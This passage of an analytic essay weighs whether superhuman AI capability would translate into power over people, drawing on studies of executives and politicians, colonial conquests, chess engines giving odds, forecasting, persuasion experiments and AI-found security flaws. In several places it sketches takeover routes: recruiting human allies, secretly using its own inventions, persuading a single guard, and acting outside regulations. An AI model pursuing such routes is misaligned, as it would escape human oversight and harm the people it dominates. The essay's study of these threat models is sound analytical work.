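Chief executives and politicians have more direct power over other people. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same Swedish military tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company between 2004 and 2010. They also had each man's height and a psychologist's rating of his maturity, persistence and emotional stability. The median head of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) ranked above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, 92 per cent in the psychologist's rating and 74 per cent in height. Cognitive ability was about half as strong a predictor of who would run a company as the psychologist's rating. An extra centimetre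 of height made about as much difference to the prediction as 0.9 of an IQ point.

With all three traits combined, the median head of a large company ranked above 95 per cent of men, but more than 60,000 men still had a better combination. The figures imply that only about 150 men in the sample ran large companies, so if companies had chosen strictly by these traits, fewer than a hundred men would have ranked above the median head. Many able men no doubt preferred to be doctors or professors. But even among men who had gone into management, those with a better combination than the median large-company head outnumbered large-company heads by more than a hundred to one. Large-company heads earned about 12 times as much as other men, and still about 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the traits, so the traits explained only about a tenth of the pay advantage, measured on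 a logarithmic scale.

Politicians follow a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the Swedish test scores to everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Candidates who won seats scored higher than those who lost, mayors scored higher than ordinary councillors, and members of parliament scored higher still. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, by 70 per cent of the margin by which they outscored the population, so a privileged upbringing cannot account for most of the difference. On the usual IQ scale, the Swedish results come out as follows:

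| Group of Swedish men | Cognitive score, converted to IQ |
|---|---|
| Mayors (average) | 110 |
| Members of parliament (average) | 113 |
| Heads of large companies (median) | 114 |
| Men earning over €60,000 a year (average) | about 115 |

For comparison, a man needs a score of about 125 to be in the top 5 per cent. Doctors had the highest scores of any occupation that Dal Bó and colleagues examined. Academic economists and political scientists also scored above the politicians, but had some of the lowest ratings for leadership.

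Ability seems to help people reach positions of power, but many people outside those positions have enough of it too. This is roughly what one would expect from Grace's argument. However, the army tested these men at 18 with puzzles and vocabulary questions, while capability, as premise 3 uses the term, includes what people learn later. A mayor of 50 may be far better than most people at reading a budget or judging which colleagues will keep a promise, despite an unremarkable test score at 18. The studies are therefore better evidence about general intelligence than about political skill, and they may understate how much capability contributes to power.

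### Leaders too clever for their followers

Great intelligence might even be a handicap to a leader. The psychologist Dean Simonton suggested in 1985 that people cannot follow the reasoning of a leader who is more than about one standard deviation cleverer than they are. At the same time, anyone cleverer than the leader can find faults in the leader's plans and become a rival. A leader x standard deviations above the group's average can therefore win over the people between x − 1 and x, but has to worry about everyone above x. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal population below x, the leader's supporters outnumber the potential critics by

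2Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1) − 1.

This is largest when x = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. A leader at that level can win over 31 per cent of the group and faces possible criticism from 12 per cent. A leader three standard deviations above the average has hardly any rivals, but only about 2 per cent of the group can understand what the leader says.

Simonton later tested the idea with Antonakis and House in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They collected ratings of 379 middle managers in 30 countries, mostly from the managers' subordinates, and had complete data, including intelligence scores, for 171 of them. The researchers predicted that the best-rated managers would have an IQ of about 124, because office staff average about 106. For most leadership styles considered effective, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and were falling by 128.

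The fall in ratings is less certain than the rise. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve, and any quadratic curve that flattens must then turn down. If scores followed a normal curve, only about ten of the 171 managers were above 128. The ratings also measured how the managers came across, not what they achieved. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that very clever leaders should have less trouble in strategic roles, where others judge them mainly by results. Antonakis and colleagues cite a similar split among American presidents. The more brilliant presidents seem to have performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins.

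Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders cannot simplify their ideas without sounding condescending. If they could, they would no longer be limited by being hard to follow, and extra intelligence would help them, though by smaller and smaller amounts. An AI might well be able to do this, since it can explain the same plan differently to each listener without anyone noticing.

Researchers using larger samples have found no level of intelligence above which a higher score is useless or harmful. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris analysed four long-term studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States, comparing ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Ability explained between almost none and about a quarter of the variation, depending on the outcome. Allowing for a curved relationship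 usually explained only about a tenth of a percentage point more.

Even a sample of that size would normally include only about 65 people with an IQ above 145. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have directed for decades, gives better evidence about the extremes. It recruited children who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about age 13. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), Kimberley Robertson, Stijn Smeets, Lubinski and Benbow divided children in the top 1 per cent into quarters by their mathematics scores. The top quarter were later more likely than the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, publish scientific research and hold patents.

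Terviö reports research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues which found that in Finland, about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. This does not contradict the findings on executives and politicians, because a patent does not give its holder command over other people. Intelligence may contribute more to invention than to authority. People who invent something rarely keep the power it brings, because employers, customers and governments get most of it. An AI that invented things in secret and used them itself would not have to share that power.

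### Why weak correlations among people prove little

All these studies compare people with other people. If the human range is narrow, ability could have a small effect within it and a very large effect outside it. Similarly, height does little to predict who will score most in a professional basketball league, because nearly all the players are tall, but any team in the league would easily beat a team of ten-year-olds.

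A wider range of ability can make ability matter much more to success. Suppose that ability has a correlation of 0.3 with some measure of success. Ability then explains 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the variance in success, and luck, upbringing and everything else account for the other 91 per cent. Now suppose that the spread of ability becomes ten times as wide, each extra unit of ability brings as much success as before, and nothing else changes. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the variance due to ability grows by a factor of 10², from 9 to 900, while the rest stays at 91. Ability then explains 900 ÷ (900 + 91), or about 91 per cent. The abler of two people picked at random will be more successful about 60 per cent of the time in the original population and about 90 per cent of the time in the more varied one.

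This calculation is a good reply to anyone who infers from the modest scores of chief executives that a far more capable AI would gain little power. But it doesn't show that the AI would gain a lot, because it measures how far ability decides who comes out ahead, not how much they gain. On Grace's figures, 30 extra IQ points are worth $6,000 to $18,500 a year. If we pretend that IQ is an evenly spaced scale with no upper limit, 300 extra points are worth $60,000 to $185,000, which would make someone comfortable but wouldn't give them power over others. If each 30 points instead raises income by a fixed percentage, Grace's range is 12 to 37 per cent of an average income of $50,000. Ten such increases would multiply that income by between 3 and 23, to at most about $1.2 million a year, which many people already earn without dominating anyone.

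Wages may be the wrong measure of whether ability gives people power over others, because they show what people will pay for ability in peaceful trade. Premise 3 is about fights over a single prize, in which a small advantage can be enough to take everything. The studies of income and careers include almost no such fights.

The calculation also assumed that each unit of ability is worth as much as the one before. People who believe in saturation deny this, and data from inside the human range cannot settle who is right, because a curve that levels off at ten times the human range may look straight within it. Factors other than ability may also differ. For example, an AI that people distrusted and barred from owning property would be worse off in those respects than any of the men in the Swedish registers.

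Grace replies that the human range is not narrow. She compares the 2,000 Elo points between the worst and best chess players with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random, which she roughly estimates at 400 to 2,800 points. If people differed as much in every useful skill, and the most skilled still had little power, this would count against premise 3. But people don't gain political power by playing chess well, so her reply depends on people differing as widely in persuasion or planning, for which there are no such ratings.

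Grace also notes that elephants have not triumphed over gnats, although they are much cleverer. But elephants have little to gain from ruling gnats. People do want things from elephants, such as their ivory and land, and have taken both. Yet malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, even though people are far cleverer than mosquitoes and have tried hard to get rid of the disease. A large gap in intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee control over everything, but it has been enough to prevent any other species from having a say in how people use the Earth. Grace would attribute this more to accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence, but the result for other animals is the same either way.

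### Conquest without superior minds

Human history includes some very large gaps in power. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and in 1521 he and his allies captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of many thousands nearby. There is no reason to believe the Spaniards had better brains than the people they conquered.

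The Spaniards did have steel swords and armour, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. They also had knowledge their opponents lacked. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage, whereas Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob fits this well, since the Spaniards could draw on discoveries from all over Europe and Asia that had never reached the Americas. Disease helped them too. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

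In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers these events alongside a third case. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century with at most a few thousand men. New diseases can't explain his success, because Europe and Asia already shared most of theirs. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is divided internally. Its technology and its skill in strategy and diplomacy have to be better than its opponents', but not enormously better. He therefore finds it less far-fetched that an AI with a moderate advantage could take over.

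Historians have disputed the claim that a few hundred Europeans defeated an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises that indigenous soldiers did most of the fighting. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for generations. The Spaniards could not have won without them. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala to recover, and if the Tlaxcalans had turned on them, the expedition would probably have ended there.

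The allies' role is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, since he counts diplomacy among the conquerors' strengths, but it shows that Cortés needed helpers, like every other human conqueror. Those helpers had their own plans and used him against an enemy they already hated. An AI too weak to defeat humanity by itself might likewise find people who wanted its help against other people. The Tlaxcalans were important enough to Spain to keep some self-government and certain privileges, but they still became subjects of the Spanish Crown.

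Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the invaders won, but other invasions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico. The Mapuche in southern Chile kept their independence for roughly three centuries, partly by learning to fight on horseback. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests sometimes succeed, so these failures do not prove him wrong. They do suggest that a moderate technological lead does not reliably bring victory, especially against people who have time to adopt the same technology.

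Like other colonial conquests, these cases support premise 4, but they also show that a narrow range of native ability cannot by itself explain why people live in peace. An AI might therefore not need to be far more intelligent than people to dominate them, if it had better weapons and could find enough allies.

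## Where extra intelligence stops adding power

The saturation reply holds that extra capability eventually stops adding power. Evidence from inside the human range cannot show whether this is true. Tasks on which programs have already surpassed people, or on which skilled people seem close to a natural limit, are a better test.

### Kinds of headroom

Grace gives several reasons why a task may leave little room to improve on human performance. People may already be close to the best possible result, as in noughts and crosses or solving a Rubik's cube. On other tasks, people fall short of perfection but already get most of the value. In Grace's example, if today's forks deliver 95 per cent of the value that any fork could, the best possible fork would be only about 5 per cent more useful. Other tasks, perhaps including weather forecasting, become intractable just above the human level because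 each further gain takes far more work than the one before.

Contests are different because the value of a performance depends on how good the opponent is. A lawyer who improves will win more cases until the lawyers on the other side improve too. Grace expects AI to have plenty of room to beat people in contests, but not to win a bigger prize than a person could. A superhuman general who wins a war over a province gains the same province that a human general would have gained.

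Premise 3 is about contests, so evidence that value has levelled off is only weak evidence that power has too. Suppose two companies sell forks at the same price and every buyer picks the better one. If one company's fork is 1 per cent better, that company will take the whole market, although its customers hardly benefit. Levelling off protects the weaker side only if it stops the stronger side from winning reliably, as it does in noughts and crosses.

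### How much material skill can offset in chess

In chess, a player who already wins almost every game can keep improving with little effect on results. By the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a draw as half a point. An 800-point lead gives 0.99, and a 1,200-point lead gives 0.999. The first 400 points therefore add about 0.41 to the expected score, the next 400 about 0.08, and the next 400 less than 0.01. Anyone who looked only at results would wrongly conclude that skill stops mattering at a lead of about 800 points. Further skill becomes visible only if the stronger player starts with a handicap, or "gives odds".

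Chess masters once routinely gave odds to weaker players. According to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, often beat amateurs after removing one of his own knights or rooks, or even his queen. Programs now give odds to grandmasters. In January 2016 Komodo, then one of the strongest programs, played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top ten players. According to *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Komodo drew the first three games, two in which it started a pawn down and one in which it played without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. In the last game it gave Nakamura three free moves and won.

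An extra knight seemed to be too large an advantage for even a much stronger chess engine to overcome. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes how he beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in 2020 with an extra knight, although he had hardly played a serious game for three years. Komodo was rated about 900 Elo points higher, so without the extra knight he would have expected to score less than one point in a hundred games. He won by making skill matter less: he exchanged pieces whenever he could, even when that meant losing a pawn, and chose openings in which locked pawns leave little room for tactics.

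Within a few years this defence stopped working so well. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a version that started without a knight, with six wins, two losses and two draws. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that Navara's advice was much like Smerdon's, to exchange queens and keep the position quiet. The developers then trained a special network for such games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, explains that it trained by playing against a program that imitates strong human players. In December 2024 the new version faced Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won only one game of fourteen and lost six.

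The new network avoids exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the side that is behind is better off with eight units of material against nine than with four against five. The network also sets traps that people often fall into. In 2016, Komodo played as if its opponent would see everything it saw, which Kaufman called a poor assumption in a handicap game. Much of the improvement came from exploiting human weaknesses, since no program could beat a perfect opponent after giving up a queen.

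Later matches used larger handicaps and different speeds. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Uri Blass and Kaufman discuss a slow match that Leela narrowly lost and Leela's results in one-minute games without its queen. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slow games against 17 players, from good club players to an international master, who each had an extra rook.

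| Program's handicap | Human opponent | Human's starting time | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Smerdon, 2020 | rapid | 17% |
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 30% |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 68% |
| Knight | Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 44% |
| Knight | Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 minutes | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 minutes | 68% |
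| Rook | Jerusalem players, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 71% |
| Queen | Top online players, to January 2025 | 1 minute | 81% |

Thinking time makes a large difference to how well humans do against the program. Benjamin, a former US champion well below the world elite, beat it with an hour on his clock, while Nakamura lost 14–2 with three minutes. Even so, Nakamura did well compared with other players in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4 per cent in 80 such games, as Kaufman (posting as lkaufman, 2025) noted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* With a rook missing, the program performed like a player rated 2,909 in three-minute games against top-50 grandmasters, but like one rated 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That 588-point difference exceeds the usual gap of about 500 between the two speeds, so time to think seems to be worth even more to a player who has extra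 material to protect.

The strength of the human matters too. In March 2026 the Leela team offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 quick games in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, won 20–14. The team estimates that in slow games the program would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2,400 if it played without a rook, and with one rated about 2,600 if it played without a knight. Only a few hundred people in the world reach that higher rating.

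These handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the textbook count, a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, and each side starts with 39 points besides the king. A program without its queen still has 30, about three quarters of its opponent's total. No chess program can beat a grandmaster if it starts with only a king and two pawns, and an AI in conflict with humanity might start with almost nothing of its own.

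### What the chessboard leaves out

In other ways, chess may also overstate what skill can do. Both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a coup or an epidemic. The human player also cannot ask a friend or another program for help.

People may also only need to avoid losing. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with an online rating of about 2,080, posted three draws against the program in the discussion of Nakamura's match. With an extra rook, he locked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth until the game counted as a draw. But the program readily accepts a draw when it is behind, and most conflicts have no rule that ends them after a period without change, so an AI could keep looking for a way to break the deadlock.

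The fixed rules also limit the program. It can't win over its opponent's pieces, make new ones, move twice in a row or lie about how a bishop moves. In politics and war, the clever side can do something like each of these.

Extra skill eventually stops helping much in chess, but only far above human level. The best programs draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments give them openings that favour one side, to produce some wins. Extra skill now gives a program almost no advantage against the others, though it still helps against grandmasters. In more important contests, a limit that far above human level would not protect people.

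### Predicting lives and events

Planning depends on prediction, so a limit on prediction might also limit power. One of the largest tests of such a limit is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues. They gave 160 research teams data from the Fragile Families study, which followed more than 4,000 children born in American cities around 2000. The teams used almost 13,000 variables about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

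Salganik and colleagues scored predictions on cases the teams had not seen, with 0 meaning no better than always guessing the average and 1 meaning perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by a specialist did almost as well. Different methods also made errors on the same children, which suggests that the data lacked the necessary information and better analysis would not have helped.

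Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They traced errors to influences that the surveys did not measure and to events that happened after the predictors' data ended. A superintelligence given the same files would have lacked the same information. It could predict better with more data, such as everyone's messages, but even those would not include future accidents.

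Forecasts of public events allow a direct comparison between AI and skilled people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They thought most of the remaining error was impossible to remove.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The comparison was imperfect because the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional forecasters and AI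 systems on the same questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted five AI systems among the top ten in an open Metaculus tournament.

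We would see this if AI and people were both close to a ceiling, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way up. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports some evidence for a ceiling. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, reliably beat it. But AI systems have reached this level so recently that another year of results would be much more informative.

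Even near a ceiling, a small gain in accuracy can be valuable in a contest. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A small gain in forecasting accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Part of any forecaster's error comes from luck, which nobody can remove. If the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent has one of 0.22. Suppose a market sells tickets for 60 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens. Someone who knows the true chance will make an average profit of 17 per cent on each ticket. If they stake a quarter of their current money on each of 100 such bets in turn, they will typically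 end up with almost nine times what they started with.

Some companies say their AIs already make money by forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believed him, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. Large bets also move the price, so profits cannot grow at that rate for long.

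Choosing between plans requires answering conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, and these are harder than standard forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI had done significantly worse on them a year earlier. Experts thought it was still behind the best people on such questions. Both people and AI have also done badly at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, but AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

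### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the standard example of a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors spread to larger weather systems, and that they spread fastest at the smallest scales. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized storms to the largest ones, and that each step at smaller scales takes half as long as the step above it. Observing the air in finer and finer detail would then extend the forecast from 7 days to 10.5, then to 12.25, but never beyond 14, because 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … never exceeds that total. Meteorologists usually put the real limit at about two weeks.

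Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasting in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting conditions for past dates until its forecasts matched what had happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts retained some skill for more than 30 days. They concluded that good forecasts are possible far beyond two weeks if the starting data are accurate enough.

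But they found those starting conditions by using the later weather, which no forecaster has. The improvement may also have come partly from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. When they put the same conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the errors fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. Selz and Craig had already reported in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) a more basic problem, which is that very small errors grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in conventional physical models. If GraphCast shares this flaw, its results can't be used to show that the real atmosphere lacks a limit. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but nobody has yet beaten it without using the later weather.

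Even a firm limit on prediction may not reduce an AI's power much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it responds when the temperature changes. An AI that could not foresee a crisis two months ahead might still handle it better than anyone else when it came. Unpredictability protects the weaker side mainly against long plans that leave no chance to correct mistakes.

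### Persuasion and model size

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything could gain power without force. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues had 24 language models of different sizes write messages on ten American political issues and showed the messages to about 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and the biggest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherent, on-topic messages, which the best models already did almost every time.

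Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues then tested persuasion through conversation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Training a model with ten times as much computation increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. At that rate, moving people by about another five points would take a thousand times as much computation.

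Extra training aimed at persuasion and better instructions both helped more, raising the effect by as much as 51 per cent and 27 per cent respectively. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, people's views moved by about 16 points on average, compared with about 9 across all conditions.

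These results mainly show diminishing returns to model size, though people often cite them as evidence of saturation. Special training can make a model more capable at persuasion without making it larger. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to show that better training also stops helping, and these experiments did not reach that point.

They also measured opinions after a single conversation, when participants had nothing at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something different, that AI would not greatly outdo people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Changing someone's view of housing policy by 16 points is very different from persuading a guard to open a door. But an AI might need to persuade only one guard, and it could spend months choosing which one. An average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how the most persuadable of them would respond.

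### Waiting for the world

Extra intelligence may also stop adding power because its owner has to wait or lacks other resources. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the way that economists think about labour or land. For example, an air force needs both pilots and planes, and more pilots don't help if it has run out of planes. Amodei suggested that intelligence can likewise be limited by the speed of the outside world, lack of data, chaotic systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

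He still thought that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because intelligence can find ways round some of its limits. For example, about one drug in ten that enters human trials reaches the market. If AI could raise this to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Trials might also become shorter, since it takes fewer patients to detect a large benefit than a small one.

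Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions. They argue that a new method has to become a useful product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers who had relied on a central steam engine. On this view, if AI suddenly became more capable in the laboratory, things elsewhere would change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require proof of safety.

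Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could avoid most of the waiting for experiments by replacing many of them with simulations, learning more from existing data, and using its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They also expect it to design its machines with large safety margins, so that the machines work even if some of its guesses are wrong. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make something like a microscopic self-replicating factory easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

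Safety margins are probably the best of these ideas, because they reduce the need to know things exactly. An engineer who is unsure whether a bridge will need to carry 10 tonnes or 20 can build it for 40. This works only if the unknown quantity lies within a known range. A margin does not help someone who has left out a whole process, such as an immune reaction that nobody has observed.

Physical delays, such as the time cells take to grow, slow everyone, but a criminal doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Much of the delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe limits how quickly AI can benefit people who follow the rules, but does little to slow an AI that breaks them. It may even help such an AI, since the people trying to stop it would still need budgets and court orders. Amodei seems to see this difference. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) treats a large population of brilliant AI systems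 as a possible threat to national security, although he had earlier argued that the same kind of population would need years to cure diseases.

### Options nobody had thought of

All these limits apply to tasks that people already know. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superior mind could find methods nobody had thought of. They compare a fight against superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" meeting a modern army. A cavalry officer then might have correctly believed that horses could not get much faster, but he could not have inferred anything about machine guns from that.

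This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the known limits that people are safe. But it does not by itself show that many such methods exist, or that an AI could find and build them quickly. The officer's opponents had a century of industry behind them as well as better ideas. One way to test the reply is to see whether AI finds something important that experts missed in fields they have searched for years.

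Cryptography is such a field, because attackers have strong reasons to look for weaknesses and researchers become famous for finding them. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and its designers intend it to resist quantum computers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems with a special structure.

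The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2^1,024 steps, while one that needs n^(log₂ n) steps would take 2^100, which is still far too many to carry out. The true figures depend on details of the attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, though it expects the attack to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

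AI found an option that experts had missed, but this did not give anyone the power to read the world's messages. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. Greater intelligence can rule out options as well as find them, and a correct proof limits every attacker, however intelligent, as long as its assumptions hold. An attacker who cannot break a code may still be able to steal the key, for example.

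The published results may not be the most serious ones. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) also reports unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. US officials responded by urging a faster switch to newer systems, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot judge how significant the discoveries are.

Flaws in ordinary software are easier to exploit. In October 2026 security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, after auditing it with OpenAI and Google models. Anyone can read PHP's source code, so people could have found the flaws earlier. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the maintainers released fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*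 (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

Defenders kept up, but with some disruption. When a series of technology failures hit large organisations in November, the government and the companies found no evidence that cyberattacks had caused them. But the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed one of the failures, at the National Security Agency, on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

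The defenders of PHP also benefited because the people who found the flaws wanted to fix them. If attackers and defenders use equally good AI, a defender who searches first can remove most of the flaws that an attacker would find. But a more capable attacker may find flaws that the defender missed, and one flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose the defenders' AI finds all but 20 of the flaws in a program, and the attacker's AI has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of those 20. The attacker then has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

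## How capabilities spread, and when a lead lasts

The attacker in that example needed a better AI than the defenders had. According to the diffusion reply, nobody keeps such an advantage for long. That protects people only if AI systems stay close to one another in ability and people stay close to AI systems. The evidence about AI systems is fairly encouraging so far, since the best freely available models are only months behind the best commercial ones. Whether people can keep up depends on how far they can rely on systems that are smarter than they are.

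### How a capability gets from one developer to another

Published research is the oldest way for capabilities to spread. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and a year later OpenAI built its first GPT model on it. Developers who use a published method don't have to repeat the inventors' failed experiments. The leading companies now publish much less about their methods, although Chinese developers of open-weight models often explain how they trained them.

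When employees leave a company, they take much of its private knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. An engineer who changes jobs can't legally take any code, but will remember which approaches failed, and this alone may save the new employer months of experiments.

An open-weight release spreads a whole capability at once, because anyone with enough chips can run the model the same day and retrain it for purposes its developer forbids. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

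In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The developer needs only an account, not the rival's parameters or methods. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of them was Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

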